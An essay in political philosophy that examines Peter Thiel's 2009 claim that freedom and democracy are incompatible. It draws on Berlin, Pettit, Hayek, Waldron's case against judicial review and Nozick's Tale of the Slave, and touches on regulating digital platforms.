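# Liberty, Majority Rule and Technology Founders: Whether Libertarian and Democratic Commitments Are Compatible, and What Follows for Regulating Platforms

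## The claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible

Libertarianism is the view that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, and that the state may do little beyond protecting those rights. Democracy is a way of making binding collective decisions in which the participants count as equals at an essential stage. The phrase "liberal democracy" suggests that liberty and democracy belong together, and tyrants have usually suppressed both. But a majority can vote to take something that a libertarian thinks nobody may take. Philosophers disagree about how deep that conflict goes.

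In April 2009 the American investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". The statement appeared in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), published in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Later articles about Thiel returned to the claim. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, used it to explain Thiel's support for Donald Trump. *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy* (2025), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, still put the claim in the present tense.

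Whether Thiel was right depends a good deal on what "freedom" and "democracy" mean, and on which kind of libertarian is using the words.

### Libertarians, classical liberals and anarchists

In nineteenth-century France, "libertarian" was a label for communist anarchists. Liberals who disliked the growth of the state after the Second World War adopted the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*. Their central claim is that nobody, including a public official, may start using force against another person. If a private citizen may not force a neighbour to pay for a stranger's medicine, a tax official may not either.

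Libertarians disagree about how much government passes that test. Robert Nozick, the philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) brought the view into academic debate, defended a minimal state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, such a state may provide police, courts and an army, but may not conscript soldiers, support the poor from taxes or even build public roads. Anarcho-capitalists think this is still too much government and would leave protection to private firms that people hire.

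Classical liberals share the libertarian's confidence in markets and suspicion of government, but they allow the state more tasks. Many accept taxes for public goods, such as clean air or street lighting, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid. Some, including the economist Friedrich Hayek, also accept a modest social minimum for the poor. The distinction is not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) places libertarians at one end of a classical liberal spectrum. Thiel does not keep the terms separate either. He calls himself a libertarian and, in the next paragraph, speaks of the challenges facing "all classical liberals".

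### Democracy and majority rule

The definition of democracy at the head of this section comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* and is deliberately thin. It fits a club or a firm as well as a state. The equality it requires may be no more than one vote each in a parliamentary election, or it may extend to an equal part in the discussion beforehand. The definition also does not imply that democracy is good, so someone can agree that a procedure is democratic and still think it a bad way to settle the matter.

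Majority rule is a narrower idea than democracy. It is the rule that the option favoured by more than half of the voters binds everyone. A democracy can use other rules, such as requiring two thirds for some decisions, and a junta can settle its disputes by majority vote without governing the country democratically.

Libertarians often question whether a majority vote binds the people who lose it. The philosopher Michael Huemer imagines seven friends in a bar who vote, six to one, that the seventh should pay for all the drinks. Hardly anyone thinks the seventh now owes the money. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Uneasy Marriage of Liberty and Democracy* opens with this case and then discusses constitutional limits, which put some decisions beyond the power of an ordinary majority. Under the usual arrangement, a bill of rights lists certain freedoms, and the majority may regulate whatever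 the list leaves out. If chess is not on the list, a majority may pass a stupid but lawful ban on it. A libertarian wants the constitution to list the majority's powers instead and leave everything else to individuals.

That is a demand for democracy with a smaller scope, which most libertarians can accept. Only anarchists have no use for voting. Even in a minimal state, people have to decide how to run the police and the army, and they vote because they will never all agree. Libertarians who allow the state to supply public goods also need voting to decide on those goods and the taxes that fund them.

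### Three conceptions of freedom

Isaiah Berlin, in an essay of 1958, separated two ideas that the word "freedom" covers. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. Positive liberty is governing oneself, which in politics includes sharing in making the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a smoker who drives across town for cigarettes and will miss an important train because of it. Nobody blocks the road, so the smoker is free in the negative sense. In the positive sense the smoker is unfree, because a craving is doing the steering. (Some writers use "positive freedom" differently. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom emptywheel's *Freedom And Equality* quotes, means by it a rich set of opportunities that a person can actually use.)

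The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit and others have revived a conception of freedom that they trace to the Roman republic. They define freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if the doors stay open for years, anyone who walks through them depends on the doorkeeper's permission.

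The verdicts about freedom differ in the case of a trumpet player who rents a flat. Her easygoing landlord lets her play at any hour, but under the lease he could forbid it tomorrow. Then the tenants buy the building together. Each gets one vote on the house rules, and the majority bans brass instruments after eight in the evening.

On the negative conception, the tenant was freer under the landlord because nobody interfered with her. On the positive conception, in its political form, she is freer as a co-owner because she now has a share in making the rules that the landlord used to make for her, even though she lost this vote. On the non-domination view, she was never free under the landlord, since he could have silenced her on a whim. Whether she is free now depends on what constrains the other tenants. She has gained freedom if they must give notice, follow a known procedure and apply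 the same rules to themselves, but not if they can single her out whenever she annoys them, because she would then be subject to the arbitrary power of several people instead of one.

Each conception has a weakness. Suppose she is the only musician in the building and loses every vote for twenty years. Calling her free because she took part in the votes seems to mock her, and Berlin's liberal followers make this complaint about permanent minorities under majority rule. The negative conception has trouble with the kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this conception, a slave becomes freer by getting better at pleasing the owner. Defenders of negative liberty answer that a slave always faces a higher chance of interference than a citizen does, and that this is enough to explain the slave's unfreedom. Pettit's side replies that a master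 who is unlikely to interfere is still a master, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Whether Thiel's claim is true depends partly on which of these conceptions of freedom is used. If freedom includes a share in making the laws, then a people without democracy lacks part of its freedom, and the two can hardly be incompatible. Much the same holds for republicans who think that state power is arbitrary unless citizens control it together. The claim is most plausible if freedom means non-interference. Berlin noted that this negative liberty has no necessary connection with any form of government, since a dictator might interfere with people less than a parliament does. The definition of negative liberty therefore neither guarantees liberty under democracy nor rules it out, and the question has to be settled by looking at what democracies do.

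### What a digital platform is

A digital platform is an online service, such as a social network or an app store, whose owner sets the rules under which others speak or trade. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines the term more narrowly, as a service that stores information at a user's request and also disseminates it to the public, as Virkkunen (2025) explained in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. A service does not count if public dissemination is only a minor side feature, so a newspaper does not become a platform by having a comment section. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, groups social media, marketplaces and app stores with cloud services as "hosting" and reserves "platform" for hosts that spread what they store.

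Regulating a platform means setting legal rules for how its owner treats users, competitors or the public. In moderation, the owner enforces its own rules, for example when a social network deletes a post. A law that requires the network to tell the post's author why it was deleted, or to hear an appeal, is regulation, as is a law that requires an app store to let developers take payments through a rival service.

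### Thiel's argument

Thiel wrote his essay as one of three replies to Patri Friedman, whose Seasteading Institute promotes settlements on the open ocean. Friedman had argued that libertarians put too much faith in advocacy and should build working examples of a freer society. Thiel agreed, and told the story of how he came to agree. As a philosophy student at Stanford in the late 1980s he started a newspaper to fight campus orthodoxy. It helped to undo the university's speech codes, but otherwise, he thought, it had mostly preached to the choir. In Manhattan in the 1990s, as a lawyer and trader, he watched clever friends give up on politics. Then came the financial crisis. Put in order, with the autobiography removed, his reasoning runs roughly like this:

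1. Free markets are unpopular with voters. In his words, "capitalism simply is not that popular with the crowd".
2. Since 1920 the electorate and the welfare state have grown in ways that hurt libertarians. He names the "vast increase in welfare beneficiaries" and the extension of the vote to women, and calls both groups "notoriously tough for libertarians". Together, he thinks, they have made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms.
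3. Educating the public has failed. The effort has become "a fool's errand", and he takes the response to the crisis, more debt and more government, as proof.
4. So democratic politics will not deliver freedom.
5. Politics does not cover every possible future, because new technology can open places that it does not reach.
6. So libertarians should stop trying to win at politics and look for an escape from it.

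Thiel offers little support for the first three steps. His evidence that markets are unpopular is mainly his own experience and that of his friends. He still held this view in a later interview with the Hoover Institution, where he called libertarians "permanently fringe". His historical evidence is the depression of 1920–21, which he says was the last in America that the government did not meet with massive intervention. It was short, and a boom followed. He calls the 1920s the last decade in which one could be "genuinely optimistic about politics". The dates fit his argument poorly, because American women won the vote nationwide in August 1920, at the start of the decade he praises. He could answer that a new electorate takes time to change policy, but then he would need evidence of the later change, and the essay contains none. Economists have since studied the question using data on suffrage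 and public spending.

Thiel's argument about escape is more careful than his reputation suggests. He considers three routes: cyberspace, outer space and the ocean. In cyberspace, PayPal was meant to create a world currency beyond government control, and companies like Facebook let people form communities across national borders. He concedes that these worlds are virtual and that the escape "may be more imaginary than real". He does not expect outer space to be open to libertarian settlers before the second half of this century. He considers ocean settlements more tentative than the internet but far more realistic than space travel. He also warns against assuming that technology will bring freedom on its own, and describes a "deadly race" between politics and technology that a single inventor might decide.

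### The note on women's suffrage

Most of the anger in 2009 was about the line on women voters. Thiel responded on 1 May with a short note in Cato Unbound, *Your Suffrage Isn’t in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (2009), which the journal also appended to the essay. He wrote that he had only made a "commonplace statistical observation" about the gender gap in voting. He called it absurd to suggest that anyone will take away women's votes or that doing so would solve the country's problems. He did not think that "any class of people should be disenfranchised". But he had "little hope that voting will make things better", and he thought other rights were under attack in America, where the government imprisoned people for using mild drugs, tortured prisoners and made citizens bail out reckless banks.

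Jason Kuznicki of the Cato Institute, who had wanted the issue to be a public test of a radical branch of libertarianism, made a similar defence. *libertarians and women*, a critical blog post by djw (2009), quotes him as saying that Thiel never claimed women should be denied the vote. Kuznicki thought libertarians simply had to persuade women more effectively. Angry Bear's *At CATO, knowing how to diagram–or read–a sentence is an impediment*, from another hostile blog, objects that Thiel still blamed women's suffrage for the death of capitalist democracy, whatever he proposed to do about it.

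Both sides read the text correctly, since Thiel did not call for taking the vote from anyone but did list women's votes among the causes of what he regretted. The note does not retract that premise. But Kuznicki's defence damages the essay more than it appears to. If better persuasion could win these voters over, the conflict between freedom and democracy is temporary, and Thiel's third step, that educating the public is hopeless, is wrong.

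### The gap in the argument

If all of Thiel's premises are true, they show that American voters, over about ninety years, did not choose freedom as he understands it. This is a much weaker claim than that freedom and democracy are incompatible, which means that no society can have both. If a town votes down a public library every year for a generation, it doesn't follow that voting is incompatible with libraries, and the next town may have one. Similarly, an electorate of convinced libertarians could vote for a minimal state and get it. Such an electorate may never exist, but that would be because too few people want a minimal state.

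Chait reports that Thiel thinks freedom and democracy are incompatible "because" capitalism is unpopular, but Chait supplied the "because" himself. In Thiel's essay, the remark about capitalism comes two paragraphs after the one about democracy, in a passage on his years in Manhattan. Still, it is hard to find any other reason in the essay. Few people would remember the essay if Thiel had made only the more modest claim in the journal's own summary of his position, that democratic politics is "unlikely to bring about libertarian outcomes".

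Thiel's argument also slips from "freedom" to "capitalism". The voters he complains about may care a great deal about free speech, or about not being tortured, and still want a public pension. His premises concern only economic freedom as libertarians define it. A social democrat would say that these voters did choose freedom and that Thiel does not recognise it.

A libertarian could try to support the incompatibility claim with an argument about how voting works. Public choice, which studies voters, politicians and officials on the economist's assumption that they pursue their own interests, suggests that voters have little reason to inform themselves and that small organised groups can exploit this. If so, democracies might drift towards more government even where most citizens don't want it. That would show only a tendency, which falls short of incompatibility and counts against democracy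 only if some other system does better. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which discusses libertarian doubts about voters at length and with some sympathy, says that democracies have "a far better track record" on individual rights to social and economic liberty than any other kind of regime.

The other way to defend the incompatibility claim is to argue from rights. If a person's property should not be subject to a vote, then a majority with the power to tax wrongs that person whatever it decides. This does produce a real incompatibility, but a king who taxes commits the same wrong, so the objection is to the taxing state and not to elections in particular. It also leaves room for the remedy that most libertarians prefer, which is to keep elections but narrow what they can decide.

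The remaining questions are whether any of these stronger versions is true and whether the answer matters for technology law. Thiel's first escape route connects them, because if online services are a refuge from majorities, a parliament that regulates them is closing off the way out. But the people who use a platform live under its owner's rules, much as the trumpet player lived under her landlord's, and may have their own reasons for wanting a say. Someone who distrusts majorities could still want the law to restrain the owner, and a convinced democrat could think a particular platform law is bad.

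## Whether limits on majorities are compatible with democracy

The claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible can mean three things. The first is contradiction, where the two ideals exclude each other by definition, as "married" and "bachelor" do, so nobody could even describe a society that had both. The second is impossibility, where people can describe a free democracy but could not have one, just as no mayor could run a growing city with cheap housing and a ban on new building. The third and mildest is erosion, where a society can have both for a while, but democracy gradually weakens freedom unless people keep working to preserve it.

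These claims need different evidence. A coherent description of a free democracy is enough to refute the claim that freedom and democracy contradict each other, and one working example shows that they can coexist. Judging whether one erodes the other requires following many countries for a long time.

### Who governs and how far government reaches

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, treats "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" as logically distinct questions, so he argues that a dictator might interfere with people less than a parliament does.

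In *The Constitution of Liberty*, first published in 1960, Hayek (2011) draws the same distinction. He treats liberalism as a view about what the law should contain and democracy as a way of deciding what the law will be. By liberalism he means the nineteenth-century European doctrine of limiting the state's coercive power. Its opposite is totalitarianism, while the opposite of democracy is authoritarian government. Since the opposites differ, a country can have either ideal without the other.

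If the two questions really are separate, there should be four kinds of government, and history has rough examples of all four.

| | Limited reach | Unlimited reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic** | West Germany after 1949, where a court could strike down laws that breached basic rights | Athens in 406 BC, when the assembly condemned eight generals to death in a single vote |
| **Authoritarian** | Hong Kong under British governors, with low taxes, independent courts and, until 1985, no elected legislators | The Soviet Union under Stalin |

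Athens and Hong Kong are imperfect examples. Athens excluded women, slaves and foreigners from the assembly, so it was a democracy only among its male citizens. Hong Kong's governor kept wide emergency powers in reserve and answered to ministers in an elected government in London. A republican like Pettit would also deny that Hong Kong's residents were free, because they depended on rulers who could interfere with them but happened not to.

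West Germany is enough to show that liberty and democracy do not contradict each other. Whether it also shows that they can coexist in practice depends on how strictly one defines liberty. West Germany taxed incomes, conscripted young men and ran public pensions. Many classical liberals could still call it a free country, but someone who accepts only Nozick's minimal state could not. That person would have to leave the top left cell empty, and the bottom left one too, since Hong Kong also collected taxes and built public housing. No known government meets so strict a standard, so democracies do no worse by it than other governments.

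Limits in law also differ from limits in practice, and a written limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. New Zealand's single-chamber parliament can pass almost any statute by an ordinary majority, and no court may refuse to apply it, yet New Zealanders are among the freest people in the world. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, but the state suppressed both.

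The table cannot settle the claim about erosion, because it shows where countries stood and not where they were heading. In *Liberalism's Uneasy Relationship with Democracy*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026) lists democracies that brought authoritarians to power: Germany in 1933 and, more recently, Russia, Venezuela, Turkey, Nicaragua and Hungary. The German case is less clear than it may seem. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, got its two-thirds majority after the regime had shut out the Communist deputies and sent storm troopers into the chamber.

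These cases are also hard to use against democracy because in most of them freedom and fair elections declined together, as one would expect if each supported the other. Thiel needs cases in which elections stay fair while liberty shrinks. The segregated American South does not qualify, even though white majorities voted for its laws, because most of its black citizens could not vote. The growth of taxes and welfare spending in stable democracies fits better, but only for people who consider taxes a loss of freedom.

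Neither Berlin nor Hayek drew Thiel's conclusion. Berlin allowed that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other regimes do. Hayek gave three reasons for preferring democracy, whatever one makes of his later remarks on Pinochet's Chile. First, counting heads is less wasteful than fighting. Second, the few who hold coercive power are less likely to abuse it if the people under them can take it back. Third, taking part in public affairs teaches a population to understand them, which Hayek, following Tocqueville, considered the most powerful reason. He added that a majority has to want liberty, which would have little chance if people relied on the mere existence of democracy to preserve it.

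### The fear of majority tyranny

Arguing in 1787 for the new American constitution, James Madison worried about factions, meaning groups that unite around an interest opposed to other people's rights. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but voting puts a majority faction in power. Madison's examples were largely economic, such as schemes to cancel debts or divide property equally. His remedy was a large republic, which would contain so many interests that no single one could easily form a majority.

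Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, asked where an American wronged by the majority could turn, since the majority formed public opinion, chose the legislature and filled the juries. He feared the majority's hold over thought even more than its laws. John Stuart Mill developed that fear in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that neighbours can enforce conformity without passing any law. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) notes that Mill's one criticism of Tocqueville, made before *On Liberty*, was that the phrase "tyranny of the majority" would give conservatives a slogan against progressive legislation.

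The phrase "tyranny of the majority" covers two different complaints. Madison was mainly worried about creditors and landowners, while Tocqueville and Mill were mainly worried about dissenters. A constitution could protect dissenters and still let voters decide how to regulate property.

### Rights that democracy needs

Majority rule itself depends on some rights, because a vote can't show what the majority wants if the government jails opposition speakers, bans their meetings or removes their supporters from the electoral register. Limits that protect speech, assembly and the vote keep the current majority from making itself permanent, so it is hard to call them undemocratic. Rights of property and contract, by contrast, rule out certain outcomes even when people have voted for them fairly.

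The line between the two groups is not sharp. A libertarian will point out that an opposition needs some private property, because a government that owns every printing press can silence its critics without banning anything. A social democrat will reply that citizens who cannot read, or who work sixteen hours a day, need schools and labour laws before their votes are worth much. Both are right up to a point, but either argument, taken far enough, would make almost any right a condition of democracy.

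The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a majority has authority over people only if it does not treat them with contempt. If a gang of terrorists votes on what to do with a hostage, giving the hostage a ballot doesn't make the vote legitimate. On this view, democracy loses nothing when a court strikes down a law that really does violate the condition. Waldron replies that no society has ever met the condition if it requires everyone to hold the correct view of everyone else's rights. If it requires only that people take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are, a decent society meets it even when its majority makes a mistake.

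At the other extreme, *Democracy and Judicial Review* describes a political conception on which the democratic process itself is the constitution. On this view, equal votes, majority decision and competition between parties already force the sides to listen to each other and compromise, so a fair society needs no further list of protected results.

Limits on results do make decisions less democratic. If a constitution requires a two-thirds vote to change a rule about property, 34 voters out of 100 can defeat the other 66. Everyone still has one ballot, but a vote to keep the rule counts twice as much as a vote to change it. Majority rule is the only method that treats both the voters and the options equally.

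Hayek argues that limits on majorities are compatible with democracy because a majority's authority was never unlimited. People accept being outvoted because they share some deeper principles with those who outvote them, and the majority's power extends only as far as those principles do. There may therefore be things that "nobody has power to do". He also observes that democracy can expand by letting more people vote or by putting more questions to the vote, and that hardly anyone thinks every such expansion is an improvement. For example, few people want young children to vote, or want a vote on what their neighbours have for dinner.

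But limiting which questions a majority may decide is very different from limiting who may vote. A bill of rights binds every voter alike. Hayek went on to suggest that reasonable people might want to exclude government employees, or everyone who receives public charity, from voting. If the law takes the vote from pensioners on public assistance, they no longer count as equals at any stage, and the system becomes less democratic under the definition used here.

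### Waldron's case against judicial review

In the United States and many other countries, judges enforce constitutional limits. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known argument against strong judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute that the legislature has passed. He does not object to courts stopping ministers or police officers from exceeding their legal powers.

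1. The society has a democracy in reasonably good order, with fair elections and a legislature that debates seriously.
2. It also has independent courts in reasonably good order.
3. Most of its people and officials care about individual and minority rights.
4. They still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are. If there is a bill of rights, both sides can find support in it.
5. The disagreement needs settling, so the society must have a procedure that people on both sides can accept as fair.
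6. Courts are no more likely than legislatures to reach the right answer.
7. Legislatures treat citizens as equals in reaching an answer, and courts do not.
8. So the legislature should have the last word.

The first four premises describe the society Waldron has in mind, and he says the argument may fail elsewhere. The sixth and seventh need the most defence. For the sixth, Waldron cites the British parliament of the 1960s, which legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults, liberalised abortion and abolished capital punishment without any court forcing it to. By contrast, American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. Judges also have to discuss moral questions in terms of texts and precedents. In *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, only a few paragraphs of a fifty-page opinion dealt with the moral question.

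For the seventh premise, Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why those people should decide, and why the ones who agreed with her did not count for more. A legislature can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing its members, who then had equal votes among themselves. A supreme court has a harder time answering. Elected politicians appointed its judges, which gives it some democratic standing, but much less than a legislature has. The judges also settle disagreements by majority vote, often five to four, although they represent nobody and so cannot claim equal votes on anyone's behalf.

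One reply is that the people have already agreed to the limits. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens, and when they later ignored his pleas they were carrying out his wishes. A bill of rights could bind a majority in the same way. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, addresses the obvious difficulty of how a founding convention can pre-empt the consent of people who come later, and defends constitutional limits as restraints that a democracy places on itself.

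Waldron objects that Ulysses knew exactly what he was ruling out, while a people that adopts "freedom of speech" has not decided whether the phrase covers campaign spending. When citizens disagree about that a century later, they are reasoning, not giving in to temptation. The objection is strong against vague clauses but much weaker against precise ones. A clause such as "The next election shall take place within five years" leaves a court little to interpret, and it guards against a predictable temptation, a government's wish to stay in office. Precommitment is therefore a stronger argument for firm rules about how a democracy runs than for letting judges develop broad rights.

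Other critics say that minorities need courts because they will always lose votes. Waldron responds by distinguishing a decisional minority, the group that loses the vote, from a topical minority, the group whose rights the vote concerns. The two often differ; for example, many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. Waldron does not consider losing a vote oppression in itself. He reserves the term "tyranny of the majority" for cases where the two minorities coincide and the decision is also wrong, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators vote against it.

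Waldron concedes that some minorities face entrenched hostility and share too few interests with other groups to build alliances. In those cases his third premise fails and judicial review has some plausibility, but it helps only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators. Its defenders usually assume that sympathy for an unpopular group will be found among the elite, and Waldron suspects this assumption reflects an old prejudice against ordinary voters. He also doubts their favourite example, *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. He considers it a great decision, but argues that ending segregation ultimately required a statute, the Civil Rights Act. Somin credits constitutional limits with the same result. Neither account is fully right, since the court acted a decade before Congress but could not end segregation alone.

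The most damaging reply accepts that judges are no wiser than legislators. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, compares judicial review to a criminal jury. If the aim were to make the fewest mistakes, a bare majority of jurors would be enough. American federal courts require all twelve to agree because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If violating a fundamental right is worse than protecting it too generously, a country can reasonably give both the legislature and the courts a veto. A law that threatens the right must then pass two bodies, and each might notice a danger the other missed.

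On this argument, the conclusion does not follow from the sixth premise, because courts can improve the outcome without being better judges of rights. But the argument works only where one kind of error is worse than the other. Waldron notes that a court can violate rights by striking down a law that protects them, and supporters of the 170 labour laws thought courts had done exactly that. Fallon agrees that courts should do less when fundamental rights conflict.

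Some countries have a compromise. British judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights. This embarrasses the government and opens a fast route for amending the law, but the statute stays in force until parliament acts. Waldron's argument does not rule out this weak form of review. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon goes further and defends it for the outcomes it can produce, though she accepts that a badly functioning democracy may need strong review.

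### Limits that majorities can rewrite

The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Can Liberalism Survive in Democracy?*, doubts that constitutional limits will restrain a majority for long. A constitution is a set of rules for making rules, including rules for changing the constitution itself. If it blocked the redistribution that most voters want, they would amend it. He therefore expects constitutions to forbid some things, such as segregated buses, while leaving governments almost free to tax and borrow.

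American history supports this, though removing a constitutional limit took more than a bare majority. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895. Authorising one took until 1913, when the Sixteenth Amendment was ratified after winning the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Hungary's limits were weaker. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats with about 53 per cent of the vote, which let it write a new constitution on its own. The constitution then failed to restrain him. According to Somin, Orbán used state power against the opposition for sixteen years, until voters removed him in 2026 in such a landslide that his rigged electoral map worked against him.

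West Germany's founders tried to solve this problem by putting human dignity and the democratic order beyond any amendment. Even that protection depends on judges and officials who will enforce it. Athens had a procedure for challenging illegal proposals, and a citizen invoked it to try to save the generals. According to the historian Xenophon, the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing as they wished, and the objectors withdrew after a threat to try them along with the accused.

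Somin would rely less on any single barrier. He wants government to do fewer things, so that a hostile majority has fewer tools, and he would shift many decisions to local governments or the private sector, where people can choose by moving or switching provider. He also wants legislatures to restrict emergency powers tightly and courts to demand proof that an emergency exists. He would bar people with a record of anti-democratic acts from office, as some post-communist countries barred former secret police agents.

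The proposal to decentralise conflicts with Madison's view that small communities are the most likely to be oppressive, because one interest can easily dominate them. The history of segregation supports him, since southern states and towns imposed it and national institutions ended it. Somin can answer that a local tyranny is easier to escape than a national one, which is true for those who can afford to leave.

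Libertarians would also struggle to get these limits adopted, because an electorate that wants a large state will not vote to shrink it. The same unpopularity made Thiel despair of politics. Limits on emergency powers are more likely to be adopted, because every party expects to be in opposition one day and none can be sure who will govern during the next crisis.

### Three votes

Suppose a parliament votes to close a newspaper that has exposed corruption in the governing party. Everyone discussed so far has a reason to object. The closure makes it harder for the public to learn things that could change its mind, so even a democrat who recognises no limit except current majority opinion should worry that this opinion will be harder to discover next year. Fallon's argument also applies fully, because a court that wrongly keeps a newspaper open usually does little harm. Waldron would say that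 a parliament which does this has stopped taking rights seriously, so his defence of legislatures no longer applies to it. The case is harder if the newspaper printed troop positions in wartime, because people who value a free press could then disagree in good faith about the law, and the dispute over who should decide returns.

A vote to make platforms check their users' ages, as some legislatures already require, falls between the categories. The law closes no forum and silences no party, but adults may have to identify themselves before reading or posting about politics, and some will stay away, so it burdens a right that democracy needs. A check that confirms only that someone is over sixteen, and keeps no record, burdens speech much less than one that stores copies of users' passports. Under a constitution that lists protected freedoms, the dispute would be about whether they include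 anonymous speech. Under the libertarian alternative, which lists the majority's powers, the government would first have to show that it has authority over the matter.

The vote also reveals a gap in Waldron's account of fairness, because the law mainly affects people who are too young to vote and so had no equal say in it. Children have no equal say in compulsory schooling either, but few people call it tyranny, because they assume that adults are trying to act in children's interests. That assumption would fail if legislators were only responding to a panic about teenagers, and it would then be useful for a court to ask for evidence.

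The theories disagree most about the 40 per cent tax. Suppose it applies to all income above a high threshold. The losers can still publish, organise and campaign for repeal, so the vote leaves democracy intact. Waldron counts the legitimacy of redistribution among the questions on which reasonable people disagree. High earners may well be both the topical and the decisional minority here, but they are hardly isolated, and they have money, allies and access to politicians. Hayek objects to majorities that write rules in their own favour, so he would scrutinise this tax more closely than a flat 40 per cent tax on everyone. Fallon's comparison of errors does not clearly settle the case, because a libertarian thinks the tax violates a right, while a social democrat thinks striking it down would violate one.

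Democratic theory alone therefore gives no reason to treat the tax like the closing of the newspaper. A libertarian who wants to prohibit the tax regardless of how people vote has to show that people's ownership of their earnings was not created by law and cannot be revised by a majority, as Nozick tried to do.

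## The argument from self-ownership

The libertarian objection to the 40 per cent tax usually rests on self-ownership, the claim that people have the same full rights over themselves that an owner has over a thing.

Much of the claim's appeal comes from cases that have nothing to do with tax. Suppose a country votes to hold a kidney lottery. Every healthy adult enters, the draw is fair, the losers give up one kidney each, and thousands of patients live who would have died. Most people think this would be wrong however large the majority was, and "it's her kidney" seems a good enough explanation. Libertarians think the same explanation covers her working hours. Their argument runs like this:

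1. Each person fully owns himself or herself.
2. This ownership includes control over one's labour and over what other people freely pay for it.
3. A majority that directs someone's labour, or takes part of the proceeds, without that person's consent is claiming to own part of the person.
4. Nobody can come to own part of a person without that person's consent, and losing a vote is not consent.
5. So a majority has no right to direct people's work or tax their earnings. It may only do what any individual may do, which is to stop people from violating rights.

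Robert Nozick based the first premise on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. *La abolición de la política* (Schwember and Fuentes Caro, 2025) describes how he pictured rights as a line around each person that others may cross only with permission. He also rejected the democratic argument that people should have a say in whatever deeply affects them, pointing out that rejected suitors get no vote on a woman's choice of husband, even though it may affect them more than anything else in their lives.

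### The Tale of the Slave

In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) asks the reader to imagine being a slave whose situation improves in stages. At stage 1, a brutal master beats you on a whim and calls you out in the middle of the night. At stage 2, he beats you only for breaking stated rules, such as by missing a work quota, and gives you some free time. At stage 3, he has a group of slaves and divides things among them on decent grounds like need and merit. At stage 4, he requires three days' work a week and leaves you the other four.

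At stage 5 you may live in the city and take any job if you send the master three-sevenths (about 43 per cent) of your wages. He can change that fraction, call you back if an emergency threatens his land, and forbid pastimes that put his income at risk, such as mountain climbing and smoking. His demands now look a lot like income tax, conscription and public health law.

Voting begins at stage 6, when the master lets his 10,000 other slaves decide together, after open discussion, how much to take from everyone's earnings and what to forbid. If he can't take this power back, Nozick says, you now have "one 10,000-headed master". At stage 7 you may join the discussion, still without a vote. At stage 8 the others promise to count your vote if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened. At stage 9 they always count your vote with theirs, but it changes the result only in an exact tie.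 Nozick then asks which transition "made it no longer the tale of a slave".

Nozick's intended answer is that none of them did. *A Heap of Slavery*, a blog post about the tale, denies that his argument is merely a version of the heap paradox, in which someone adds pebbles one at a time and argues that since no single pebble turns a non-heap into a heap, there are no heaps. That seems right, because at all nine stages other people have the final decision about what you must hand over and what you may do. If that is what makes someone a slave, none of the reforms ends the slavery.

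The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023), a sympathetic account, concludes that voting does not protect anyone's rights. It adds that a majority's violation of rights is in one way worse than a master's, because "the will of the people" lends it a moral authority that a master's whim lacks.

### Shares in one another

Nozick told a companion story about how a large democratic state could grow out of a minimal one by consent. People start raising money by selling shares in themselves. One sells the right to decide whether she may take drugs, another the right to decide whose services he may buy. Few sell themselves completely. After years of trading, the shares are so widely scattered that people must keep attending meetings to decide what others may do, and some make a profession of representing shareholders. A convention then simplifies the system by giving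 each person one vote in decisions about everyone. The resulting assembly is too big, so only people who can cast 100,000 votes may attend.

The result looks like a modern democracy. Nozick called it demoktesis, or "ownership of the people, by the people, and for the people".

If everyone had sold their shares freely, it would be hard to see who had a complaint, but children never sold any and some adults refused to. Schwember and Fuentes Caro point out that the story depends on these two groups, because the system can include them only by force. Nozick's objection is therefore to rule without consent. This fits awkwardly with the Tale of the Slave, which is powerful simply because the slave lives under other people's decisions. Someone who had agreed to stage 9 at the outset would live exactly the same life as the slave who arrived there from stage 1, but would have no complaint on Nozick's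 theory.

(Some readers of Nozick's later books thought he had given up libertarianism. In a 2001 interview, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes, he called these rumours "much exaggerated".)

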